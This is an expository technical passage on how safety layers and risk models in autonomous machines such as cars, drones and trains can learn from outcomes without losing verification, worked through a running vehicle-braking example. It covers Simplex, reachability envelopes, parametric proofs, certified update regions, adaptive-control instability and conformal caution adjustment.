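# How safety-critical autonomous systems learn from the outcomes of their own decisions

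## Safety layers, risk models and the loop that connects them

A safety-critical autonomous system is a machine that chooses its own actions and can injure people or wreck property when an action goes wrong. Driverless cars, drones and automatic insulin pumps are examples. Many of these machines have a safety layer, a component that can override the main controller. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) describes it as an automatic process that monitors the system at run time and modifies an intended action to prevent a potential catastrophic failure. Engineers also call it a shield, a safety filter or runtime assurance. Every safety layer contains a risk model, which is whatever it uses to estimate the likelihood or severity of harm from a given state and action. It may be a one-line formula for stopping distance or a large neural network.

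Any risk model is somewhat wrong, and operating the system produces evidence of how wrong. For example, the brakes may be weaker than the formula assumed, or the obstacle that triggered an emergency stop may turn out to be a plastic bag. Engineers would like the machine, or at least the next version of its software, to learn from these outcomes. But they also have to verify the safety layer, which means showing by proof, or by analysis and testing accepted for approval, that it meets a stated safety requirement. This verification covers only the version of the layer that they examined.

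*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how a safety layer rescued a student pilot in May 2016. The student passed out while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity over Arizona, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. As the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Auto GCAS compared the path of a possible recovery with the terrain below, and needed no model of the main controller, in this case the pilot.

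### The Simplex architecture

*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes the Simplex architecture, the classic design for a safety layer. Its usual modern form combines two controllers. The performance controller carries out the task; it may be complex or learned, and it needs no verification. The backup controller is simpler and verified. A decision rule selects which one controls the machine, and it must switch to the backup controller before the system leaves the safety envelope, the set of states from which the system can provably be kept safe under stated assumptions.

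The envelope excludes some states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and traveling toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything, but no controller can prevent the crash. A rule that triggered only after a violation would therefore always act too late.

*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) applies the architecture to a delivery robot that should stay within one metre of its planned path on a two-metre-wide sidewalk. The performance controller comes from reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and the backup controller is an established geometric path-follower. In each control cycle, the decision rule predicts where the performance controller's command would put the robot one step later. If that state lies inside the envelope, the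 command goes through. Otherwise the backup controller takes over and keeps control for a minimum "dwell time", because rapid switching between two controllers can make a system unstable even when each is stable by itself.

The decision rule doesn't have to establish that the performance controller is right. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates this with a sorting program. If engineers can verify a slow sorting algorithm but not a fast one, they can still use the fast one, provided that a small verified checker confirms its output is in order and the slow one can take over if the check fails or time runs out. Commands to a physical machine are harder to check than a sorted list, so Simplex only checks whether the state after the command is still recoverable. Sha finds the same principle in the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated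 normal controller should keep the aircraft within the stability envelope of a secondary controller based on control laws from the older 747.

Other safety layers adjust commands instead of switching controllers. These filters leave an acceptable command alone and replace an unacceptable one with the nearest acceptable command, which makes interventions smoother. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning machines, lists three requirements for such filters: fresh state estimates with justified uncertainty bounds, corrective actions that the machine can carry out, and a fallback for when the optimisation fails. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that the safety layer and the planner can fail at once if they share the same corrupted camera stream or map, a risk that applies to both designs.

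### The braking example

The running example from here on is a vehicle approaching a stationary obstacle at 10 m/s (36 km/h). According to its model, it can brake at 5 m/s². The backup controller only applies full braking.

With constant deceleration a, a vehicle at speed v needs v/a seconds to stop. Its average speed during that time is v/2, so it covers v²/(2a), which here comes to 10 m. Real brakes don't match the model exactly, however. Pads wear, roads get wet, loads change. The designers therefore assume a disturbance bound d, a maximum gap between the model and the machine's real behaviour, and set it at 2 m/s². The true deceleration could then lie anywhere from 3 to 7 m/s², and the envelope has to hold for the worst of these values:

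v²/(2(a − d)) = 100/(2 × 3) ≈ 16.7 m.

The vehicle must start braking at least 16.7 m before the obstacle. If the brakes perform exactly as modelled, it stops 6.7 m short of the obstacle, a margin needed because their actual performance is uncertain.

The decision rule also has to account for where the vehicle will be at the next check. At ten decisions a second, the vehicle covers a metre between checks. At 17 m it is still inside the envelope, but if it held its speed it would be outside the envelope, at 16 m, by the next check. The safety layer therefore has to brake at 17 m.

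The guarantee holds only if the bound on deceleration is correct. Suppose oil on the road cuts the true deceleration to 2.5 m/s², which is 0.5 m/s² below the assumed worst case. The vehicle starts braking 16.7 m from the obstacle, as designed, and hits it at about 4 m/s. The proof is still valid, but one of its assumptions was false. Hsu and colleagues make the general point that a safety guarantee has only ever meant that a system avoids a specified class of failures under stated conditions, not that it is absolutely safe.

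Hsu and colleagues also distinguish two forms of this guarantee. A robust guarantee, like the one above, covers every disturbance within the bound. A probabilistic guarantee assumes a distribution of disturbances and allows a small probability of failure, so the vehicle might stop in time on 99.9% of approaches. They consider the probabilistic form suitable for a robot vacuum cleaner but are more wary of it for cars, because a statistical assessment can miss rare and extreme events.

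A single formula can describe the envelope for a braking car, but often not for an aircraft or a walking robot. Designers then either compute a region of safe states in advance or simulate the backup manoeuvre on board at every step. The choice matters for learning because, as Hobbs and colleagues note, on-board simulation copes better with changes in the model. Engineers only have to update the simulation's parameters, whereas they would have to compute a new region of safe states. However, the simulation becomes more sensitive to noise as the manoeuvre gets longer.

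### The loop from decision to update

Learning from outcomes adds a six-step loop around the safety layers and risk models: estimate the risk, act or intervene, observe the outcome, attribute it to its causes, update, and check the update.

The risk model estimates that the vehicle at 17 m would leave the envelope if it held its speed, so the safety layer brakes. The safety layer should log both the command that the performance controller proposed and the one that the vehicle executed, because, as *Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out, frequent corrections can conceal an unsafe policy. A log of only the executed commands would show a vehicle that always brakes in time.

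The vehicle stops after 14 m, so its average observed deceleration is about 3.6 m/s². This is 1.4 m/s² less than the model predicted but still within the bound.

Attribution means working out why an outcome occurred. Worn brake pads will affect every later stop, a wet road affects only stops on wet roads, and a faulty speed sensor would mean that the brakes were fine but the measurement was wrong. Each cause calls for a different correction, and the stopping distance alone isn't enough to identify it. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, describe the same problem in an underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline. Murky water can degrade its sonar, and a strong current can change how it responds to commands. Either could cause a collision despite a proof of safety. They propose a separate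 monitor for each assumption behind the proof, and a logical formula that combines the monitors' confidence values and leaves out assumptions that don't currently matter. For instance, once the sonar has detected an obstacle, the formula ignores the chance of overlooking one. Their position paper leaves open how a vehicle should react when confidence falls, partly because a sensible reaction requires knowing the cause.

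The update that follows attribution may be as small as a new value for expected braking strength or as large as retraining the performance controller on examples of its own interventions.

The last step is to check the update, which Zhou and colleagues divide into two decisions. Accepting an update means that later versions of the system build on it, while releasing it means permitting physical operation under specified conditions. A new controller that scores better in tests may deserve acceptance but still be unfit for release, because a better score doesn't establish that the controller, sensors, safety layer and backup controller work safely together.

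### What can change, and how fast

An update can change the performance controller, a caution parameter or the safety envelope itself, and which one it changes greatly affects how much of the earlier evidence remains valid.

Changing the performance controller is the easiest case. Hobbs and colleagues state that engineers don't have to repeat the verification of the safety layer when the performance controller changes, because the layer's guarantee doesn't depend on how that controller works. This holds for the braking rule, which uses only speed and distance, but less well for safety layers with learned parts. Zhou and colleagues observe that some failure detectors use the internal features of the model they monitor, so retraining that model changes the detector's inputs. A new controller can also take the machine into states that the detector's calibration data didn't cover.

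A caution parameter is a single number that makes decisions more or less conservative. Auto GCAS has a coarse version that the pilot sets by hand. Its "norm" mode keeps ordinary safety buffers, while its "min" mode shrinks them for low-level flying and gives less protection. Too much caution can cause false pull-ups, and one pilot told researchers that a single one would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. The designers settled on intervening with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. In the braking example, the caution parameter could be extra distance on top of the required 16.7 m. As long as that extra distance can't go below zero, a learning algorithm may raise or lower it without invalidating the proof. The vehicle could start braking at 20 m, for example, but waiting until 15 m would take it outside the envelope.

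The envelope is the hardest thing to change because its proof assumes the values of a and d. Lowering d from 2 to 1 m/s² would let the vehicle wait until 12.5 m. The formula would still be valid, but the guarantee would depend on whatever evidence supported the new bound.

The speed of an update also affects how it can be checked. An update after each action happens on board within a fraction of a second, as when a car re-estimates road grip while braking. That is too fast for a person to review, so any check has to be automatic and designed beforehand. An update after each mission leaves time to examine logs and run tests. A fleet-wide software release can draw on far more evidence, but the vehicles keep driving with the old risk model until it arrives.

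The robotaxi company Waymo works at this slowest speed. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a cycle that starts with a "Critic", an AI model that flags poor driving in the fleet's records. Waymo then generates better alternatives as training data, retrains the driving model, and tests the result in simulation, where the Critic verifies the fixes. Waymo releases the new version only after using its safety framework to confirm the absence of unreasonable risk. A steering committee and a safety board help judge readiness, according to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025).

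Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate on-board layer that checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo calls this layer a hard backstop but also says it is AI-based, unlike the small verified module in Simplex. The driving model, the simulator and the Critic also all derive from one underlying model. Zhou and colleagues warn that when one learned model both proposes actions and assesses their safety, the same prediction error can affect both. Waymo's arrangement is less extreme because it trains the three separately for their tasks, but a blind spot in the underlying model could plausibly persist in all of them.

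Risk also accumulates with frequent updates. Zhou and colleagues give the standard bound, in which the chance of at least one physical violation over many rounds is at most the sum of the chances in each round. If a system updates after every mission and each round carries a violation risk of at most 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one violation over 1,000 missions is at most 1 in 10. This holds only if each round's bound is valid for the system as it was in that round, so an estimate from an outdated model isn't enough.

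### Why updating conflicts with verification

A proof covers the system that was analysed, and an update produces a different system.

Simplex began as an answer to a version of this problem. Sha and colleagues had in mind factories and defence systems that kept outdated software because any change might bring them down. The usual protection was to have several computers vote on each output, which led to what they called the upgrade paradox. Upgrading a minority of the computers has no effect, and a faulty upgrade to the majority makes the system fail. Simplex let engineers run a new module on live data alongside the old one, monitor its output without using it, and switch over once the output had settled. In a demonstration with an inverted pendulum (a pole that the controller must keep upright), audience members could insert arbitrary bugs into the control software while it ran, without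 degrading the control below its original level.

That worked because the audience could change only the part on which safety didn't depend. Learning from outcomes often means correcting the part on which it does. If the brakes are weaker than assumed, a better performance controller can slow down earlier, but the safety layer's risk model is still wrong. Hobbs and colleagues ask "who checks the checker?" and note that most answers rely on keeping the checker simple enough to verify. A checker that rewrites itself is less simple, and therefore harder to verify.

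Leaving the risk model unchanged isn't safe either. Ruchkin and colleagues start from the fact that the assumptions behind a design-time proof can fail during operation even if the software doesn't change. For example, brake pads wear, and after enough wear the original proof no longer applies to the vehicle.

The FAA, the US aviation regulator, has published a roadmap that calls for separate assurance methods for "learned" AI, which stays fixed in operation, and "learning" AI, which keeps changing. According to passages quoted by Unmanned Airspace, developers can establish the safety of learned AI during design and validation, then monitor the system in service and record operational data for further training. Learning AI is harder to fit into that scheme because its adaptations may end up "weakening their original safety profile", as the FAA puts it in a passage quoted in Military & Aerospace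 Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*.

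## Theory: changing the safety envelope without losing the proof

A safety envelope can change without losing its proof if the original proof covers every envelope the system might adopt, or if the system completes a new proof before it relies on a new envelope. Methods of both kinds exist, but all of them need assumptions that the data alone can't confirm.

In the braking example, the disturbance bound of 2 m/s² means the vehicle must start braking 16.7 m before the obstacle. Suppose that after a series of good stops, the safety layer cuts the bound to 0.5 m/s². The required distance falls to 100/(2 × 4.5) ≈ 11.1 m, so the vehicle can hold its speed for another 5.6 m. But if the brakes fall short of the model by 1.5 m/s², the vehicle needs 100/(2 × 3.5) ≈ 14.3 m to stop. Because it starts braking at 11.1 m, it hits the obstacle at about 4.7 m/s.

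### Recomputing the envelope from measured errors

For most machines, engineers must compute the envelope numerically. One standard method, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, models safety as a game between a controller that steers the system away from failure and a disturbance that pushes it toward failure. Bansal, Chen and colleagues explain in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017) that the disturbance has an advantage because it can respond instantly to the controller's current choice. Real wind doesn't respond to the controller, but a controller that withstands this worst case also withstands every milder disturbance within the same bound.

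*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) uses data to change the bound in this game. It starts with a measure of distance from failure, which is positive while the machine is clear of failure and negative once failure has occurred. For the vehicle, this is the distance to the obstacle. For each state, the value function V gives the lowest value this measure will reach under the best possible control and the worst-case disturbance. The safety envelope is the set of states where V is at least zero.

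For a vehicle at distance D and speed v,

V = D − v²/(2(a − d)),

which is the gap that remains once the vehicle has stopped with the worst brakes that the bound allows. At 20 m and 10 m/s, V is 20 − 16.7 = 3.3 m. At 16.7 m it's zero, and the vehicle has to brake.

Fisac and colleagues prove that the controller can keep the machine inside any set where V is at least some nonnegative level. V already accounts for the worst possible future, so it can't fall as long as the controller follows its best strategy and the disturbance stays within the bound. In the braking example, a deceleration of 3 m/s² keeps V constant and a stronger one raises it. A vehicle that starts braking when V is 3 m therefore stops at least 3 m short of the obstacle.

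The proof also only needs the bound to be correct on the boundary of the set, because motion is continuous and the machine can only leave by crossing it. Suppose that oil covers the last 2 m of road before the obstacle and makes the brakes much weaker than the bound allows. The boundary V = 0 includes states on the oil, where a slow vehicle is very close to the obstacle. Every state on the boundary V = 3 is at least 3 m from the obstacle, so none is on the oil. The guarantee therefore fails at level 0 but still holds at level 3, provided that the vehicle brakes at 19.7 m. A machine can retreat to a safer level in this way when new data contradict the model in only part of the envelope.

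To learn the disturbance, Fisac and colleagues fit a Gaussian process to the differences between the observed motion and the model's prediction. A Gaussian process is a statistical model of an unknown function. For each state, it gives a best estimate and a standard deviation, which is small near past measurements and larger far from them. Its kernel is a formula that determines how much a measurement at one state affects the estimate at another. The new disturbance bound is an interval that should contain the true value with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the estimated braking error has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.25 m/s², the 95% interval is about ±0.5 m/s². The computer then solves the game again with the new bound, which gives a new V and a new envelope.

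The 95% applies to each state separately. To stay within a boundary, the machine needs the bound to be correct at every state on that boundary, which can be much less likely. Fisac and colleagues therefore define a global confidence, the probability that the bound is correct at every state on at least one level of V between zero and the machine's current value. When this confidence falls below a threshold, the backup controller takes over. The numerical methods available to them could only handle about 25 points at a time. They also propose a faster check that considers only the current state. It doesn't guarantee safety in the long run, so they call it a useful heuristic. In their quadrotor test, this check compensated for an envelope that was too permissive because it was based on only ten seconds of data.

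Such checks only help if the evidence arrives early enough. A drone can measure disturbances throughout its flight, but a car can measure its braking performance only when it brakes. With a bound of 0.5 m/s², the car first brakes at 11.1 m. If the true shortfall is 1.5 m/s², the car measures it 3.2 m after the last point at which full braking would have worked, and there is no safer level left to fall back to. A short brake test earlier on the approach would have given the safety layer time to react.

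The method also assumes that the disturbance depends only on the machine's state, but brake wear and weather can change it too. For conditions that change slowly, Fisac and colleagues suggest adding time as an input to the Gaussian process, so that older measurements count for less.

### Proving the envelope for every parameter value

*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes how to complete the proof before the system operates. An expert writes down the control rules and the equations of motion, using symbols for the uncertain numbers, then uses proof software to show that the rules are safe for all values that satisfy the stated conditions. The system fills in the numbers as it learns.

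One of their examples is a train that must stop before a given point on a track of unknown slope. If its brakes decelerate it at B and the slope can reduce this by at most F, the train needs a distance of at most v²/(2(B − F)) to stop from speed v. This is the vehicle's formula with different letters. The train may accelerate only if it could still stop in time after one more control cycle. The proof covers every F below B, so the train can use a lower value of F without a new proof.

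The system may only tighten its bounds. Feng and colleagues require that new knowledge never changes a state's classification from safe to unsafe, since the machine might be in that state at the time. This makes the proof possible, but the method then can't respond to brakes that get worse. In some of their simulations, the system returns to its initial wide bounds at the start of each episode, and a vehicle could likewise begin every trip with d = 2 m/s². Each trip would then need its own allowance for error, and the risk would add up over many trips.

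That allowance is necessary because measurements are noisy, so any bound inferred from them could be wrong. The designer sets a safety budget, the total probability of failure they will tolerate, and each attempt to tighten a bound from measurements uses some of it. Once the budget is used up, the system keeps operating with its bounds fixed.

With n independent measurements and normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ, the new bound is the average measurement plus zσ/√n, where z grows as the permitted probability of error shrinks. Suppose that σ is 0.5 m/s² and the vehicle allows a one-in-a-million probability of error for a single update, which makes z about 4.75. A single measurement then adds a margin of 2.4 m/s², which is useless because the bound was already 2 m/s². A hundred measurements add only 0.24 m/s², so if their average shortfall is 0.26 m/s², the new bound is 0.5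 m/s².

This calculation is only valid if the system doesn't select measurements by their results. Otherwise it could measure the brakes many times and keep the most favourable values. In Feng and colleagues' design, the component that selects measurements receives the time and place of each one, but not its value. The system also can't reuse a measurement in a later control cycle, because its position by then may depend on earlier measurements, and selecting by position could still favour certain results.

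An unknown quantity can also vary with position, as the slope of a track does. The expert then has to specify how quickly the quantity can change. For instance, if the effect of the slope changes by at most 0.01 m/s² per metre and is 0.3 m/s² here, it can't exceed 0.8 m/s² 50 m ahead.

Under the resulting theorem, the system remains safe with a probability of at least one minus the budget, provided that the initial bounds are correct, the machine behaves as the equations describe and the noise has the stated distribution. Most of the effort is expert labour. The four case studies required proofs of 32 statements. The software proved 27 automatically or with trivial guidance, and an experienced user could prove the other five in under an hour. In one simulated train task, learning raised the average score from 5.8 to 9.1, and no train with a safety layer crashed.

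### Extending the envelope one state at a time

An envelope may also be too small because the proof was crude. Computers usually can't work out exactly which states a machine will reach, so they compute a larger set that is certain to contain them. These overestimates accumulate, so the envelope leaves out some safe states.

In *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (2025), Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues start with a small recoverable region, a set of states from which they have proved that a particular backup controller keeps the machine safe. They extend the region only when the performance controller would take the machine outside it.

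When a command would take the machine outside the region, the software first expands the resulting state into a small box of neighbouring states. It computes, one control cycle at a time, every state the machine could reach from this box under the backup controller. If any of these states is forbidden, the software does not extend the region. If all paths lead into the existing region, or back into states the check has already covered, the software adds the new states to the region. If neither happens within a fixed number of cycles, the software treats the resulting state as unsafe.

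This preserves safety because none of the added states is forbidden, and from each of them the backup controller keeps the machine within the enlarged region indefinitely. The enlarged region therefore has the same two properties as the original.

Suppose the vehicle's designers had verified full braking only from speeds up to 8 m/s, and the performance controller now tries to drive at 10 m/s with the obstacle 30 m away. Even at the worst-case deceleration of 3 m/s², the vehicle would stop within 16.7 m, so the method adds this state to the region. If the obstacle were only 15 m away, the check would fail. The vehicle has learned nothing about its brakes, and d is still 2 m/s², because the only data are the states that the performance controller tries to enter. The method can remove caution that came from an incomplete proof, but it can't correct a false disturbance bound, so it is less ambitious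 than re-estimating the bound, though easier to defend.

If an extension fails, Maderbacher and colleagues' software can try to repair the backup controller. It searches for a short sequence of commands that leads back into the region, verifies the sequence, and adds it to the controller.

They tested the method on a simulated racing car. On a desktop computer, the initial region took about 20 minutes to compute and each extension took less than a second. Even a second is still slow for the braking vehicle, which travels 10 m in that time. If the on-board computer can't finish in time, the backup controller can take over while the proof runs in the background, and the result can be used next time. Repair took 4 hours for ten laps of one track and 18 hours for ten laps of another, so they recommend doing it in a simulator before deployment.

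The car needed many proofs on its first lap but only about 40 per lap later, because it kept returning to similar states. Enlarging the box by raising its parameter from 0.25 to 1 cut extensions from 2,945 to 803 over seven and a half laps, but raised interventions from 123 to 268. A larger box covers more states when the proof succeeds, but it's also more likely to contain a state that makes the proof fail.

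### Certifying a region of permitted updates

When the risk model is a neural network, it may have no single quantity like d to bound. An update can change millions of parameters at once, and engineers would normally have to retest the whole network.

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, instead compute a region of parameter values in advance. Every version of the network within this region meets a specified requirement, such as 90% accuracy on an existing task. Any learning algorithm can then propose an update. If the proposed parameters fall outside the region, the software replaces them with values inside it, normally the nearest ones. The guarantee doesn't depend on the new training data or on the algorithm.

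The caution parameter in the braking example is a one-number version of this. Its permitted region starts at zero extra distance, so the software would replace any negative proposal with zero.

For a neural network, the region is typically a box that gives each parameter a lower and an upper limit. The algorithm passes these intervals through the network layer by layer, which produces limits on the output of every network in the box. It then enlarges the box as long as the worst case still meets the requirement. The computed output limits are wider than the true ones, and the gap grows with the size of the network. In a deep network, this can leave the early layers almost unable to learn. A larger box isn't necessarily more useful, because the algorithm tends to widen the limits on parameters that barely affect the output.

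The requirement concerns average performance over a distribution of cases, which engineers have to estimate from a finite sample. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, to calculate a safety margin. With N independent examples and a probability β of being wrong, the measured error rate has to be below the permitted one by at least

√(ln(1/β)/(2N)).

For 1,000 examples and 99% confidence, this margin is 4.8 percentage points. To certify an error rate of at most 10%, engineers would have to measure a worst case of at most 5.2%. Reducing the margin to 0.01 percentage points would take about 230 million examples. The method is therefore better suited to errors that are tolerable at a rate of a few percent than to rare, catastrophic ones.

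The examples also have to be drawn independently from the distribution that the requirement covers, so engineers can't just select the hardest cases. This is a particular problem for control, because an updated controller steers the machine into different states, and the certificate may not apply to those. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested their method on image and text classifiers, where an update doesn't affect which inputs arrive next.

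### How much depends on the kernel

Feng and colleagues criticise safety guarantees based on Gaussian processes because they depend on assumptions, built into the kernel, that are "nearly impossible to validate experimentally". The braking example shows how much the kernel can matter.

Suppose a vehicle has tested its brakes many times at 8 m/s and found no shortfall, and now needs a bound for 10 m/s. Before any tests, its engineers expected braking errors with a standard deviation of 1 m/s². Fisac and colleagues used a common kernel in which the correlation between the errors at two speeds is exp(−r²/(2ℓ²)). Here r is the difference between the speeds, and the length scale ℓ represents how far apart they can be before the brakes behave differently.

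| Assumed length scale ℓ | Correlation between 8 and 10 m/s | 95% bound at 10 m/s | Required braking distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 0.98 | ±0.39 m/s² | 10.8 m |
| 2 m/s | 0.61 | ±1.56 m/s² | 14.5 m |

Both rows use the same measurements. If the brakes actually fall short by 1.5 m/s² at the higher speed, the vehicle needs 14.3 m, and only the shorter length scale keeps it safe.

Fisac and colleagues choose the length scale that best fits the data. But tests at 8 m/s contain no information about how the brakes change between 8 and 10 m/s. The confidence check doesn't fully solve this problem, because it uses the same kernel settings until the next recomputation.

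Feng and colleagues need a similar assumption when a quantity varies with position, because an expert has to specify how quickly it can change. That limit is a physical claim about one quantity, which a railway could check by surveying its gradients. A kernel is much harder to check because it implies probabilities for every possible shape of the error function. Both methods fail if their assumption is false, but engineers are more likely to discover a false limit than a badly chosen kernel.

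### The cost of recomputing the envelope

Hamilton-Jacobi methods usually compute V on a grid of states whose size grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 50 points per variable, a two-variable model needs 2,500 points and a ten-variable model needs about 10¹⁷. Herbert, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, assume a millisecond per point. At that rate, the larger grid would take about three million years.

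They split the ten-variable model of a simulated drone into two parts with four variables each and one with two, which reduced the computation to between two and three hours. They then started each update from the previous solution and solved it on a coarse grid before refining it, which brought the average update during the simulation down to 3.3 minutes. Earlier proofs had shown that starting from an old or approximate solution gives either the exact envelope or a more cautious one. The split is exact only for models with a suitable structure, which this one has because it assumes that the drone stays nearly level.

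While the computer computes the new envelope, the drone retreats to a safer level of the old V. The braking vehicle, moving at 10 m/s, would travel about 2 km during a 3.3-minute recomputation. That is fast enough to keep up with brake wear but not with a patch of oil. After a sudden change, the vehicle would have to rely on the same kind of retreat, which works only if the old bound is still correct along some safer level.

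### Adaptive controllers and unmodelled dynamics

The proofs about moving machines all assume a model with a fixed structure, in which data can adjust only certain quantities. Control engineers learned in the 1980s that relying on this assumption can go badly wrong.

An adaptive controller estimates unknown properties of a machine while it runs and adjusts its own settings to match. Theorists had proved that several such controllers were stable, meaning their errors would stay bounded, as long as the model of the machine had the right structure. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, showed that these controllers could become unstable if the machine had fast dynamics that the model left out, such as the lag of a motor or the flexing of a wing.

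The problem starts with the gain, which is how strongly the controller responds to an error. Many adaptive rules keep raising it while an error persists. In a simple version, the gain grows at a rate equal to the square of the error. A constant error of 0.1, perhaps from a small sensor offset, then adds 0.01 to the gain every second, or 36 in an hour, and the rule sets no limit. Rohrs and colleagues traced the instability to two "infinite-gain operators" in the equations, which can turn a bounded input into an unbounded output.

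In the simplified model, a high gain does no harm. But a real machine responds with a delay, and for fast enough oscillations this delay amounts to half a cycle, so a correction meant to oppose the oscillation reinforces it instead. If the gain is high enough, the oscillation grows, which increases the error and raises the gain further. Rohrs and colleagues found that either a command oscillating at certain frequencies or a disturbance in the measured output could start this process.

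The result applied to three families of adaptive controller, in both continuous and discrete time, which Rohrs's thesis, *Adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, covers. When Rohrs and colleagues (1985) published the paper in a journal, the editor noted that it had already caused years of discussion, and the journal added a commentary by the control theorist Karl Åström.

A similar gap in the model would defeat the braking proof. Suppose the learned bound of 0.5 m/s² is correct, but the brakes take 0.3 seconds to engage. The vehicle travels 3 m before it starts to slow down, so it needs 14.1 m to stop instead of 11.1 m and hits the obstacle at about 5.2 m/s. Proving safety for every value of d wouldn't help, because the equation has no term for the delay. Extending the recoverable region wouldn't help either if the check used the same equation.

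Researchers in robust adaptive control responded by restricting adaptation. A controller can stop adapting when the error is small enough to be noise, or it can continually pull its estimates back towards their starting values. It can also use projection, which confines the estimates to a fixed range, much as Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues confine updates to a certified region. All three prevent the gain from growing without limit.

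In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues use projection to prove robustness to unmodelled dynamics. When an estimate reaches the edge of its range, they can analyse the system with established linear systems theory. Their proof also removes an earlier restriction on the machine's starting state. According to a summary of this line of work by the IEEE Control Systems Society (2021), the proof covers only linear machines whose full state the controller can measure, and the unmodelled dynamics must satisfy a condition on their frequency response.

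*Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, an MIT thesis, dates the field's foundations to the early 1980s but says that practically meaningful stability margins had remained an open problem since. Even a good stability margin wouldn't make the braking vehicle safe, because stability only keeps the error bounded. If the vehicle plans to stop 1 m from an obstacle, a bounded error of 2 m can still cause a crash.

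## Theory: adjusting caution from observed losses

Proofs about a safety envelope depend on a model of the machine. Some methods need no model and use only observed results. After each decision, they make the system slightly more or less cautious, depending on the outcome. Their guarantee is weaker because it covers only the average over many decisions.

### The update rule

The basic rule comes from Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*. It adjusts a caution parameter λ, where a larger λ means bolder action. After decision t, the system observes a loss Lₜ, a number from 0 to 1 that scores how bad the outcome was, and sets

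λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ε − Lₜ).

The designers choose ε, the target for the average loss, and η, the step size. A loss above the target lowers λ, and a loss below the target raises it.

Suppose the braking vehicle adds 10 × (1 − λ) metres to its required braking distance of 16.7 m. At λ = 1 it adds nothing, and at λ = 0 it starts braking 10 m early. Each approach to an obstacle counts as one decision. The loss is 0 if the vehicle stops at least 3 m short of the obstacle, 1 if it stops less than 1 m short or hits it, and between 0 and 1 for gaps of 1 to 3 m.

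With η = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, a full loss changes λ by 0.1 × (0.05 − 1) = −0.095, so the vehicle brakes 95 cm earlier on the next approach. A loss-free approach raises λ by 0.005, so it brakes 5 cm later. It therefore takes 19 loss-free approaches to cancel one full loss, and one full loss in 20 approaches is the 5% target.

### Why the average loss stays near the target

Adding up all the updates from the first decision to decision t gives

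λₜ₊₁ = λ₁ + η(tε − total loss),

and rearranging this gives

average loss = ε + (λ₁ − λₜ₊₁)/(ηt).

This is only arithmetic, so it holds for any losses, even ones an adversary chose. The average loss can stay well above the target only if λ keeps falling, and the rest of the proof shows that λ can't keep falling.

This part needs a condition that Lekeufack and colleagues call "eventually safe". There must be some value λ_safe such that, whenever λ stays at or below it for K decisions in a row, the average loss over those decisions is at most ε. The condition allows K decisions because some machines can't become safe at once, such as a robot that needs several steps to change course.

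Now suppose that λ did fall below λ_safe − Kη, and consider the first time this happened. A single update lowers λ by at most η, so λ must have been below λ_safe for each of the previous K decisions. By the condition, their average loss was at most ε, so together those K updates can't have lowered λ. But then λ was already below λ_safe − Kη before them, which contradicts the assumption that this was the first time. Putting this lowest possible value into the equation for the average gives

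average loss ≤ ε + ((λ₁ − λ_safe)/η + K)/t.

If λ starts 1 above the safe value and K is 5, the last term is (1/0.1 + 5)/t = 15/t. The bound is 20% after 100 decisions, 6.5% after 1,000 and 5.15% after 10,000.

Lekeufack and colleagues say the guarantee needs no assumptions about the world model, but the condition that a safe setting exists is an assumption about the world. In the example, the vehicle at λ = 0 starts braking at 26.7 m, so it stops 3 m short only if its brakes deliver at least 2.1 m/s². If its sensors first detect obstacles at 30 m and ice cuts the deceleration to 1 m/s², it needs 50 m to stop, so no value of λ is safe and the bound doesn't apply. Lekeufack and colleagues acknowledge that showing a safe setting exists requires knowledge of the domain.

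The condition is also strict. With K = 5 and ε = 0.05, the losses over any five cautious decisions can add up to at most 0.25, so one full loss would violate the condition. With ε unchanged, K must be at least 20 to allow one full loss, and increasing K from 5 to 20 raises the bound after 1,000 decisions from 6.5% to 8%.

A larger step size tightens the bound. At η = 1, the bound is 5.6% after 1,000 decisions, but a single full loss moves the braking point by 9.5 m. A small step size makes the system slow to react, which led to collisions in Lekeufack and colleagues' simulated trial with pedestrians.

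### What an average leaves open

Because the bound applies to the average loss, a long clean record can offset later losses. After 1,000 clean approaches, λ has risen by 5. If the brakes then deteriorate, it takes 53 full losses in a row to bring λ back to its starting value. The average loss over all 1,053 approaches is only 5.03%, so the guarantee holds throughout.

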